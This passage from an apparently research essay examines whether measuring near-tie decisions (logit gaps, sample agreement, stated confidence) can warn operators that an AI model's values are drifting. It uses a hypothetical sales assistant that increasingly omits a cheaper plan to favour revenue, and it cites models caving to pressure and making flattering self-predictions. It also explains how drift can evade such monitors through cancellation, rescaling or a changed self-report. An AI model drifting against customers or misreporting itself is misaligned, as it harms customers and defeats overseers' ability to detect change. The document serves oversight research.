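More direct evidence comes from models that judge which of two answers is better. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressed such models and measured the share of decisions whose margin was less than twice the typical disturbance. In one family of reward models, which give each answer a score, this share fell from 24.9% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest, and the rate of flips on a standard benchmark fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges had 33%, 55% and 90% of their decisions in this range. A monitor on the last of these would have little room to register an increase, because most of the model's decisions would be close from the start.

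The number of decisions near a tie also affects how many choices a given disturbance flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compared the number of flips with the amount of probability that moved between options when its researchers shrank a decision model. On public benchmark items, many of which were probably near ties, rounding the model's parameters caused 1.83 flips per unit of probability moved. Deleting whole layers caused a median of only 0.07 flips per unit on the kinds of item the model had been built for, because the deletions changed the scale of the probabilities without changing most choices. The two results involve different items as well as different methods, so near ties don't fully explain the contrast.

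### When movements cancel

Drift can also shift different kinds of decisions in opposite directions. Suppose half of the assistant's decisions concern phone plans and half concern insurance, and a positive gap means the assistant chooses the option that is better for the customer. The assistant becomes pushier about phone plans, so their mean gap falls from 3 to 2. It becomes more scrupulous about insurance, so the mean gap there rises from 2 to 3. Overall margin density stays at 9%, and the total share of negative gaps stays at 1.2%.

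Neither total shows that 2.1% of all choices have changed. Among phone plans alone, the share of negative gaps has risen 17-fold. An operator who separated the two types, or compared each probe case with its own earlier result, would see the change immediately.

Opposite movements don't always cancel. If both groups started at a mean of 3, and one moved to 2 while the other moved to 4, margin density would rise from 2.3% to 7.9%. The first group would bring many decisions into the band, while the second would take few out because it had few there to begin with. For the movements to cancel, the group that moves away has to start closer to the boundary.

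Similar cancellation occurs in compressed models. When Shewale and colleagues compressed one small reward model, 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed. Its benchmark accuracy barely moved, from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 decisions went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right.

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, found shifts in both directions in a task that involves values more directly. They asked four models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients, Person A and Person B, then asked again after adding one sentence about the patients' backgrounds. Person B always had slightly worse medical prospects. The models tended to shift towards Person B when the added sentence described Person B as a caregiver or as poorer, and towards Person A when it described Person B as older. A sentence about the patients' sex had no meaningful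 effect. An average across these cases would understate how much the individual decisions moved, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

The size of a shift also predicted the number of flips poorly. DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities moved the most, but GPT-5-mini changed its preferred patient most often in the caregiver and income cases, apparently because DeepSeek's answers started further from an even split. Flips were more common when the two patients' medical prospects were closer. These shifts came from new information in the prompt, not from changes to the models, but value drift could plausibly be just as uneven across types of decision.

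### Jumps and misleading readings

A jump that carries most gaps past zero leaves no lead time, but a smaller jump does less harm to the method. After a jump from 4 to 2, only 2.3% of choices have flipped, and a margin density of 15.7% is still a useful warning of any further movement. The lead time depends on whether the jump is larger than the distance to the limit.

Infrequent measurement has the same effect as a jump. If the mean falls by one unit a week and operators check every six weeks, they will see a mean of 4 at one check and −2 at the next. More frequent checks help only if the system passes through the values in between. Kaplan's fine-tuning experiments produced drift of graded strength, but drift in deployed systems may not be so gradual.

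The table's last row also shows that margin density can be the same whether few or nearly all choices have flipped. It is 15.7% when the mean is 2 and 2.3% of choices have flipped, and again when the mean is −2 and 97.7% have flipped. At a mean of −4, density would be back at its original 0.135% with practically every choice reversed. The shift that Sethi and Kantardzic's detector missed was of this kind.

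The sign of the gap resolves the ambiguity, as long as operators keep the originally preferred option first. If they put the currently preferred option first, the gap can never be negative, and a system that has reversed its choices will look as decisive as it did at release.

Margin density can also rise when no choices are about to flip, as in the earlier example of a classifier with halved weights. Halving all of the assistant's gaps would raise margin density from 0.135% to 2.27%, the same increase as when the mean falls from 4 to 3.

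Real disturbances can combine shrinking with a shift. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. They measured the gap as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that the passage changed it in a fairly regular way:

new gap ≈ a × old gap + b

Across two models and four benchmarks, a ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 and b from −0.92 to −1.61, so the text both weakened the models' preferences and pushed them towards "no". For one model, on a test of whether objects appeared in the image, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. By the fitted formula, a "yes" would survive only if its initial gap was above about 1.9. A band from −1 to 1 would have missed many of the answers at risk, even though Wang and colleagues confirmed that flips were most common at small gaps.

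Applying the same formula to the assistant's original gaps would raise margin density to 39% while flipping only 1.8% of choices. If the gaps instead shift without shrinking, about 11% of choices have flipped when density reaches 39%. Operators therefore can't use margin density alone to work out how many choices have flipped. They also need to know how the gaps moved, which requires the whole distribution of gaps.

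### When the system samples its answers

So far, the system has always picked the option with the higher logit. At temperature 1, a model samples its answer, and the rival wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^gap)

A system that samples picks the rival option 1.8% of the time at a gap of 4 and 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 runs, at a gap of 7. It can pick the rival at any gap, so "before any flip" has no precise meaning. The operators have to decide how often the system may pick the rival before they count the case as flipped.

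The width of the band depends on how often the rival is allowed to win. If the limit is 5% of the time, the gap has to stay above 2.9. A band from −1 to 1 would then be much too narrow, because a decision enters it only when the rival is already winning 27% of the time.

Sampling also makes drift visible in the answers. Across all the assistant's cases, as the mean gap falls from 4 to 3 to 2, the share of sampled answers that leave out the cheaper plan rises from 2.8% to 6.9% to 15.5%. Margin density still rises by a much larger factor, but an operator without access to the logits could detect this drift by counting omissions in a thousand answers to a fixed probe set.

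Comparing single answers before and after a suspected change is less informative. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at temperature 1, changed about 13% of its decisions when the researchers sent the same request again. The models built to return decisions changed between 0% and 5% of theirs. If drift flipped another 2% of GPT-6 Luna's preferences, a single pair of runs could easily miss it.

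### Conditions for the third premise

Close decisions are most likely to multiply before choices flip when few decisions start near the boundary, the gaps move in a common direction, and each step is small compared with the distance to the limit. Operators can check the first condition at release by running a probe set and plotting the gaps. If a type of decision already has many near ties, they can track its signed gaps directly instead of waiting for its margin density to rise.

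They can't confirm the other two conditions in advance, because both depend on drift that hasn't happened yet. The best preparation is to store each signed gap with its type of decision. They can then notice when the gaps for phone plans and insurance are moving in opposite directions, or when the density of close decisions has fallen because most choices have already flipped. They would also see a large jump, but only after the choices had changed.

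## The logit gap as a measure of distance from a flip

The second premise is that the measured margin tracks the system's values. For a logit gap, this means that choices with small gaps should flip more easily than choices with large ones, and that gaps should change when, and only when, values change. Studies of compressed models strongly support the first requirement. The second requirement is much less certain, and in systems that reason before they answer, the gap may not measure closeness to a flip at all.

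### Reading the gap from a single token

The logit gap is easiest to read when the model has to answer with one label. For example, an operator could describe a customer's request and ask the model to choose between A (mention the cheaper plan) and B (leave it out).

The logit gap measures distance from a flip only if the model is about to answer with a label. If its most likely next token is "The", the logits of A and B are for answers it is unlikely to give. Shewale and colleagues checked this on 200 prompts for the three language models they used as judges. The most likely next token was A or B in 98% to 100% of cases.

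Models may also favour a label or a position regardless of what the option says. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the options swapped, and average the results. If d is the model's preference for mentioning the plan and p is its preference for whichever option has label A, the gap in favour of mentioning the plan is d + p in one order and d − p in the other, so the average is d. Shewale and colleagues averaged over both orders, as did Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

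The average gap measures the model's preference, which may differ from its behaviour. If d is 1 and p is 2, the two gaps are 3 and −1, so the model mentions the plan in one order and leaves it out in the other. In a live system, each case appears in only one order. Operators need the gap in that order to predict the model's choices, but the average is better for tracking its values.

Rounding limits the precision of the logit gap. Many models compute logits in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Felicio found that the possible values of such logits are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, and that the two leading tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps. With a spacing of 0.25, a gap between −1 and 1 inclusive can take only nine values. Felicio recomputed the model's last layer at higher precision before analysing margins. A firm that rents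 a model cannot do that, and its provider may not release the logits at all.

### Choices spread over many tokens

A real sales assistant writes sentences, and each token has its own gap. Most of these gaps have little to do with the decision. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared an 8-bit and a 4-bit version of a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. Given the same preceding text, the two versions preferred different tokens at 3.79% of 36,724 steps, or about nine times per problem. When each version generated its own text, they diverged within the first three tokens in at least half of the problems. Some differences were trivial, such as a colon in place of a full stop.

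A trivial difference in wording can change a model's final answer. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under different settings of its serving software, the program that runs the model and handles requests. On one word problem, two runs matched for the first 46% of the text, until one inserted an extra word into a restated sentence. That run answered 13, while the other gave the correct answer, 26. A monitor that measured only the gap between the final numbers would have missed the point where the runs diverged.

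Operators therefore need a way to reduce many gaps to one number. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) scores a short answer by its least certain token, because an average can hide one uncertain token. For example, nine tokens at 99% and one at 50% average 94%, even though the answer may depend entirely on the token at 50%.

The minimum margin works badly for long texts, which nearly always contain a near tie somewhere. In Rane's data, it was exactly zero for 38% of items, because the software returned probabilities at bf16 resolution. Rane used the AUC to measure how well different margins identified the items whose graded answers flipped. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped item ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The minimum margin scored 0.79 and the 10th-percentile margin scored 0.89. But output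 length alone scored 0.88, so for long answers the margin added little to the rule that long outputs flip more often.

A better approach is to measure the logit gap at the token that distinguishes the options. Suppose an agent must call either the `offer_basic` or the `offer_premium` tool. The two calls begin with the same tokens, and the gap at the first token where they differ is a true gap between the options, provided that nothing written earlier has already determined the choice.

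The logit gap is harder to interpret when the agent is choosing between calling a tool and replying in words. Suppose the token that opens a tool call has a probability of 40%, and twelve tokens that could start an ordinary sentence have 5% each. The gap between the two leading tokens is about 2.1 in favour of the call, but at temperature 1 the agent makes the call only 40% of the time. The operator has to add up the probabilities of the tokens that lead to each action before comparing the two actions.

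Turning the decision into a multiple-choice question avoids this problem. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) studied models built to score a fixed set of options, and one of its twelve tasks was to decide whether an agent should call a tool. But a model's answer to a question about a conversation may differ from what it would do in the conversation, so operators would have to compare the two on a sample of cases before relying on the question.

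The options should also differ in ways that matter. Shewale and colleagues had an original reward model and a compressed one pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. The two models picked different solutions for 50.3% of problems, but the final answers differed for only 4.5%. Most of the changed choices were between solutions with the same answer, so a monitor that counted them as close decisions would give a high reading that mattered little.

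### When reasoning settles the choice before the answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking first, and the answer token then usually states a conclusion that the text has already reached. Let r stand for one possible reasoning text. The chance that the system chooses A in case x is

P(A | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(A | x, r)

The gap at the answer token reflects only the last factor, and only for the one text the model happened to write. Suppose 60% of the sales assistant's reasoning texts end with a decision to mention the cheaper plan and 40% with a decision to leave it out, and each text produces a gap of 12 in favour of its own conclusion. Every reading would look decisive, yet the odds of mentioning the cheaper plan across all the texts are only 1.5 to 1, equivalent to a gap of 0.4.

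Experiments show this effect even with brief reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o which of two responses was better and measured the spread of probability over its possible verdicts. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation was 0.065 when the model answered directly and 0.002 when it gave a brief explanation first. In a two-way choice, those figures correspond to logit gaps of about 5.5 and 12. The drop was proportionally much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.318 to 0.215. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) likewise found that reasoning concentrated the output probabilities, in an analysis that included questions with fixed options such as yes or no.

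The lost spread across ratings contained useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi had models rate responses on a scale, then took the average of the whole probability distribution instead of the single most likely rating. With this method, models judged more accurately without an explanation than with one in 30 of 40 comparisons.

An operator could try to read the gap earlier. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) defines a "commitment point" in a reasoning text, where the model's uncertainty is most informative about whether it will fail, and treats any uncertainty remaining after that point as noise. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning* uses a more direct method. It interrupts the reasoning, adds a fixed opening for the answer and reads the probabilities of the tokens that follow. A series of such readings would show when the choice became settled in that text, but not how often other reasoning texts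 would have settled it differently.

Operators could also turn reasoning off for the probe set. This would make the gap readable, but customers use the model with reasoning on, and reasoning could reverse the model's initial preference in exactly the cases where drift matters.

### Agreement across repeated samples

Evaluators can estimate P(A | x) directly by running the same case several times and counting how often the system chooses each option. This estimate includes the variation between reasoning texts and does not require access to logits. If the system chooses the originally preferred option in a share s of the runs, the equivalent logit gap is ln(s / (1 − s)).

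The estimate is coarse when there are few runs. With eight runs, seven matching answers give an equivalent gap of 1.9, and eight give an infinite one. A case with a true gap of 3 produces eight identical answers about 68% of the time, and a case with a gap of 5 does so about 95% of the time, so eight runs can hardly distinguish the two. They are better at identifying cases very near a tie. With a gap of 1, all eight runs produce the preferred option only about 8% of the time.

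Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested agreement on three reasoning models and 17 tasks. They measured how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones, using the same AUC scale. These are the averages:

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Other sciences | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
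| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Agreement was informative in every subject, but least so in the humanities group, which included law and philosophy. Decisions about competing interests are probably more like those subjects than like mathematics. Within the range tested, agreement also did worse overall than the model's stated confidence. Using agreement to monitor drift requires knowing whether cases with low agreement are more likely to flip after the model changes, which the study did not examine.

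The other obstacle is the amount of compute required. Del and colleagues allowed each sample up to 60,000 tokens, and eight runs on a probe set of 1,000 cases would require 8,000 full reasoning texts at every check. Operators who only want to know whether the system as a whole has moved can use fewer runs per case and pool the answers. They need many runs of the same case only to find out which decisions are close.

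Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. If a system always took the most likely token and ran on perfectly consistent hardware, it would write the same reasoning every time, so agreement would be complete. Its decisions could still be fragile, because changing one token early in the reasoning might lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Small gaps flip first in compressed models

Most evidence on gaps and flips comes from quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Researchers can run the original and compressed models on the same cases, list every decision that changed, and check how large its gap was in the original model.

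In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Answers were most likely to change when the top two options had similar probabilities.

The gains and losses nearly cancelled because the incorrect answers, though fewer, were closer to a tie and so changed more often. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average difference in probability between the two leading options was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

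Later work explains why large gaps survive quantization. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that each layer of a trained model tends to introduce errors that partly cancel those from earlier layers, and that the final layer disturbs the scores of the leading tokens relatively little. In a 32-billion-parameter model, 4-bit storage changed between 8% and 13% of next-token choices, depending on the text, but lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 points.

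Shewale and colleagues expressed the pattern as a formula. They tested eight reward models, three language models acting as judges and four quantization methods. Let m be the original margin and σ the standard deviation of the changes that compression makes to the margins. If those changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A tied decision flips half the time, a decision one noise unit (one σ) from the boundary flips 16% of the time, and a decision two units away flips 2.3% of the time.

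In the 30 combinations of reward model and method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips occurred within two noise units of the boundary. The share of decisions inside that range also predicted how many would flip, with a correlation of 0.96. Such results make margin density attractive because accuracy can barely change even when decisions flip, as happened with the small reward model whose gains and losses cancelled out.

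The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 reward-model combinations, but underestimated it in two of the six combinations that involved judges. For one small judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. Some judges' decisions flipped at three to five noise units from the boundary, where the formula predicts almost no flips. The judges are ordinary language models that answer A or B, so they are more like the systems an operator would monitor than the reward models are.

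The other weakness is that measuring the flip rate directly often works better. Shewale and colleagues used 200 problems to predict how many decisions would flip on the rest of the same benchmark. The formula was off by an average of 2.35 percentage points, compared with 0.99 for the flip rate measured on the 200 problems. When they moved from one dataset to another, the formula was more accurate, with an average error of 0.59 or 1.10 points, depending on the direction, compared with 3.40 for the measured rate. Margins are therefore good for identifying which decisions are at risk and for adjusting to a new mix of cases, but they are a poor replacement for counting flips when a count is possible.

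Blagojevich and Sunderland show how the size of the disturbance matters. They tested a 9-billion-parameter decision model and four compressed versions of it on 31,275 questions. On 16.3% of the questions, the original model gave its preferred option a probability below 70%.

| Compressed version | Decisions flipped | Share of flips where the original was below 70% | Highest original probability among the flips |
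|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 183 | 100% | 66.3% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 374 | 98% | 86.7% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,108 | 90% | 94.1% |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,426 | 86% | 96.9% |

A band of logit gaps that contains every flip under a mild disturbance misses some under a stronger one. Confident decisions still rarely flipped. The most damaging version changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions that the original made with at least 90% confidence.

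Other studies find the same ordering, so the claim that small-gap decisions flip first under compression is well supported across a range of models and tasks. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, smaller original margins predicted flips for every compression method, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.99. Khan and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.959 for single tokens. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports 0.987 and 0.939 for two models that fill in many text positions at once.

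### How much gaps and choices vary without drift

A model's choices can flip even when nobody has changed it. Rane's experiment tested several serving shortcuts that are exact in theory and so should leave answers unchanged, such as reusing earlier computation when prompts begin with the same text. But the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the last digits of a logit, and that order depends on which other requests the computer is processing.

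Rane graded 3,380 answers in each run. Restarting the same configuration changed 1.38% of them from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.72%. The seven supposedly exact shortcuts changed between 1.47% and 1.78%, about as many as reordering did. Storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision changed 3.36%, well above the variation from restarting or reordering.

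Results that depended on long answers changed most often. The exact shortcuts changed about 5% to 7% of results on competition mathematics, but less than half a percent on multiple-choice knowledge questions. This is another reason to build a probe set from choices that take few tokens.

The noise floor is uncertain. Any two of Rane's three restarts differed on 25 to 62 items. When the quietest pair served as the baseline, Rane's test flagged the third restart as a significant change, although Rane had altered nothing. Rane therefore recommends at least three reference runs. Operators who run their own model can also use a kind of calculation whose results don't depend on the other requests. It was about 4% slower, but with it, restarts, reorderings and all seven shortcuts reproduced every text exactly.

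Blagojevich and Sunderland found a similar floor for decision models. Restarts, different serving software and other technical changes flipped between 0% and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. In an earlier check, logits from two servers started with identical settings differed by as much as 0.94. A difference that large could move a decision from the edge of a −1 to 1 band almost to its centre.

This noise should change margin density less than it changes individual gaps, because it moves decisions both into and out of the band. If a restart added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of the sales assistant's original gaps, margin density would rise from 0.135% to about 0.2%, far less than the rise to 2.27% when the mean falls from 4 to 3. Neither study reported margin density across restarts, so operators would have to measure it for their own system.

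### Noise has no direction, but drift may

Compression mostly acts like random noise, pushing small gaps down about as often as up. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, 47% and 51% of near ties flipped in the two models, which is what a coin toss would produce. Value drift may instead push many gaps the same way. If a push of size μ towards the rival accompanies the noise, a decision with a positive gap m flips with probability

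P(flip) = Φ((μ − m) / σ)

When every gap receives the same push, the decisions with the smallest gaps flip first, and more reliably than under random noise alone. With a push of 2 and noise of 0.5, for example, a decision with a gap of 1 flips 98% of the time and one with a gap of 3 flips 2% of the time.

Value drift is unlikely to push every decision equally. If the assistant starts to give revenue more weight, its gaps will fall fastest where the commission is largest. A decision with a gap of 4 that loses 1 unit a week flips after four weeks, while one with a gap of 2 that loses 0.2 units a week takes ten. The time to a flip is the gap divided by the rate at which it shrinks, so the decision closest to the boundary at release may not flip first. Random noise disturbs cases more evenly, which is partly why the original margin predicts flips so well in compression studies.

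Even compression can shift decisions mostly in one direction on a particular kind of case. Shewale and colleagues gave two judges pairs of answers in which the wrong answer was written to persuade. After the same 4-bit compression, one judge changed 73 decisions towards the wrong answer and 35 towards the right one. The other changed 61 towards the wrong answer and 125 towards the right one. For their reward models, the average shift on a standard benchmark did not reliably predict the direction of the harm on these harder pairs.

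These studies therefore support margin monitoring for value drift only by analogy. Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general and warns that its effect on flips "must be checked, not assumed". A suitable test would record the logit gap for each decision, train the model to change its values, save many checkpoints during training, and check whether the decisions with the smallest gaps flipped first.

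### Gaps that stretch or shrink without a change in values

Halving every gap raises margin density without changing which option the model prefers, as an earlier example showed. Further training could rescale gaps like this if it made the model more or less decisive about everything.

Compression can shrink margins. Shewale and colleagues fitted a line relating margins after compression to margins before it. The slope ranged from about 0.62, for the smallest model under the coarsest method, to about 1 for some larger models. Multiplying the sales assistant's gaps by 0.62 would raise its margin density sixfold, from 0.135% to 0.85%, without flipping any decisions. *Sirius-Tiamat* used a similar line, with a slope and an offset, and predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 percentage points at every level of quantization. In Shewale and colleagues' data, however, adding the slope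 and offset improved predictions in only 17 of 30 combinations.

The simplest correction is to divide the gaps by their spread. If an operator defines the band as one standard deviation of the current gaps on either side of zero, multiplying every gap by 0.62 shrinks the band by the same factor and leaves margin density at 0.135%. A fall in the mean from 4 to 3 with the spread unchanged still raises margin density to 2.27%. Shewale and colleagues needed a similar correction to compare models, because some families produce smaller scores than others. Compression noise fell from 0.34 times the spread of the margins in their smallest Qwen3 model to 0.10 times the spread in the largest.

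Scaling has its own problems, because drift can change the spread of the gaps. Suppose half of the assistant's gaps fall by 2 and the other half stay the same. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.4, which widens the band. The scaled density becomes about 14%, compared with 8% for a fixed band from −1 to 1. Either figure would raise an alarm, but the scaled one makes the decisions look closer to flipping than they are.

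Scaling can also hide drift completely. If every gap in a probe set equals the assistant's weight on the customer's interest multiplied by the money the customer would save, then halving that weight halves every gap and the spread. The scaled margin density stays the same, even though the assistant now gives the customer's interest half as much weight and might treat customers worse when their interest conflicts with revenue.

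Operators could guard against this by scaling the gaps against those on a separate set of control questions, such as simple factual choices that do not involve the values of concern. If the gaps shrink equally in both sets, the model has probably become less decisive in general. If they shrink only in the probe set, the considerations behind those choices probably carry less weight than before. The control questions need to match the probe cases in length and format, because a training run may affect answers to short factual questions differently from answers to other kinds of question.

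## Self-reported confidence in place of the logit gap

A firm that cannot see a model's logits can run the same case many times or ask the system one extra question about how confident it is. For the second premise to hold, the stated confidence has to fall as a choice gets closer to flipping. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it comes from factual questions.

### What the number refers to

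Suppose the sales assistant mentions the cheaper plan and reports 95% confidence. That number could be its confidence that the plan covers the customer's needs, how strongly it prefers mentioning the plan to leaving it out, or how likely it is to mention the plan if the same customer asks again. Only the last two bear directly on flips, because an assistant can be sure that the plan is suitable and still barely prefer to mention it.

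The strength of a model's preference and its chance of repeating a choice can also differ. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that chooses between two brands of diapers and always picks the likelier one. A price cut raises the probability it assigns to Pampers from 1% to 49%. The model still picks Huggies every time, so an accurate forecast of its next choice would not change. Operators should therefore ask about strength of preference when the model runs at near-zero temperature. At temperature 1, either question works.

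Most research on stated confidence measures calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is correct about 80% of the time. A choice between the customer's interest and revenue often has no agreed correct answer, so this research can show that stated confidence carries information, but not that it tracks the decision margin.

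Stated numbers don't always behave like probabilities either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options, which should total 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the total averaged between about 198% and 315% when the answer was presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it was presented as the user's. A rating of 90% for one option therefore doesn't imply 10% for its rival, so operators would have to ask about both.

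Models also have trouble acting on a probability. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told six models how often to choose each of two actions. One of them, Nemotron, was supposed to choose one action 1% of the time but chose it in 56% of its immediate answers. Three frontier models almost always took the likelier action, though they came close to the prescribed frequencies once they could use a randomizer. These results are a reason to doubt a claim such as "I would do this 70% of the time", although following a given probability is a different task from forecasting one's own choices.

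### Comparisons with other measures

Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities reach different conclusions about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models that answered without reasoning first. Token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In models that reasoned first, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, probably because the answer token reflects little of a reasoning model's uncertainty.

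Stated confidence also performs about as well as agreement across repeated samples. On 50 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that correctness had a rank correlation of 0.31 with agreement across GPT-4.1-mini's answers and 0.21 with its stated confidence. Stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold, but all the differences were within the margin of error. In the larger study by Del and colleagues, stated confidence did better overall.

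The ratings bunch near the top of the scale, which is a more serious problem for margin monitoring. In Kumaran's experiments, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models that debated causal questions never reported confidence below 60%.

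Logit gaps from −1 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 27% and 73%. If a system hardly ever states a number that low, its measured margin density will stay near zero whatever happens to its choices. A labelled scale may help. Kumaran also had the models choose from ten labelled confidence levels, and these ratings helped predict Gemma's later behaviour on the benchmark where its numerical ratings were useless.

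### Predicting reversals

Kumaran's main experiment is the most encouraging for the proposal. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 AUC, while token probabilities showed no such difference.

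Stated confidence therefore seems to partly measure how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which is closer to a decision margin than to a judgment about truth. But a model can withdraw an answer without switching to its rival. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) studied changes of mind. When models chose again with no new information and could not see their first answer, the rate of change closely followed their initial confidence (R² = 0.93). The relationship was less simple when they received advice against their first choice. The paper defines confidence as an internal estimate, so its results may not apply to a number the model states.

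Confidence measured after a reversal gives little warning. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) pressured models that answered questions about images, and found that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer. Yet no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079, on a scale from 0 to 1, under any kind of pressure. In *CRAwDAD*, models that gave in to their opponent often became more confident. As with logit gaps, operators should therefore ask how confident the system is in the option it preferred at release, not in its current choice.

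Stated confidence can also change when the answers don't. Tran (2026) took several measures from the same conversations in *Not One Belief*. With one small Qwen model, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed flat. Meanwhile, the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. A probe set should therefore include the confidence question at the same point in every conversation.

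Operators could skip confidence and ask the system directly how often it would change its choice. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did something similar. In one of nine evaluations, they measured how often models abandoned correct answers under pushback in different academic subjects, and asked the models to predict those rates. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured rates:

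| Source of the prediction | Abandoning correct answers | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The self-predictions were also flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. If a model's predictions come mostly from general knowledge about AI, they are unlikely to change when that model drifts.

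### Moral and value-laden choices

Asking models the same moral question repeatedly does reveal close decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on questions about responsibility in healthcare cases, with ten runs per condition. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 personal conflicts posted on Reddit, then changed how the stories were told. Models were more likely to reverse a verdict if their repeated answers to the original story had varied, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49.

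However, the models' confident wording was a misleading sign of how stable their verdicts were. Retelling a story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits, but it also made the explanations sound more certain, with more words like "clearly" and fewer like "perhaps". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured confidence by counting such words instead of asking the models for a number, and they changed the stories while keeping the models the same. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model's stated confidence in its moral choices predicts which ones flip after its values change.

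Numerical ratings of moral choices may be no better. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small model rated its confidence in all 31 of its responses to trolley dilemmas. The ratings averaged about 8 out of 10, although some responses made no definite choice.

The options a model is given affect how much indecision it expresses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their values, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models that could flip a coin between two patients rarely did, and were much less likely than people to express indecision. The wording of a monitor's question therefore has to stay fixed, because new wording alone could change the number of close decisions.

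The timing of the question also matters. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then tested their behaviour. Within one conversation, stated intentions correlated at 0.47 with sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others. Across separate conversations, that correlation collapsed, though stated intentions still correlated with behaviour for honesty. Models also tended to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it, so asking about confidence before the choice could change the choice. Operators should ask afterwards, ideally in a copy of the conversation that the customer never sees.

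### When the reporter changes too

Kaplan rejects self-description as a way to detect drift because the same parameters produce both the description and the behaviour. A change that makes the sales assistant give more weight to revenue could also change its description of its priorities.

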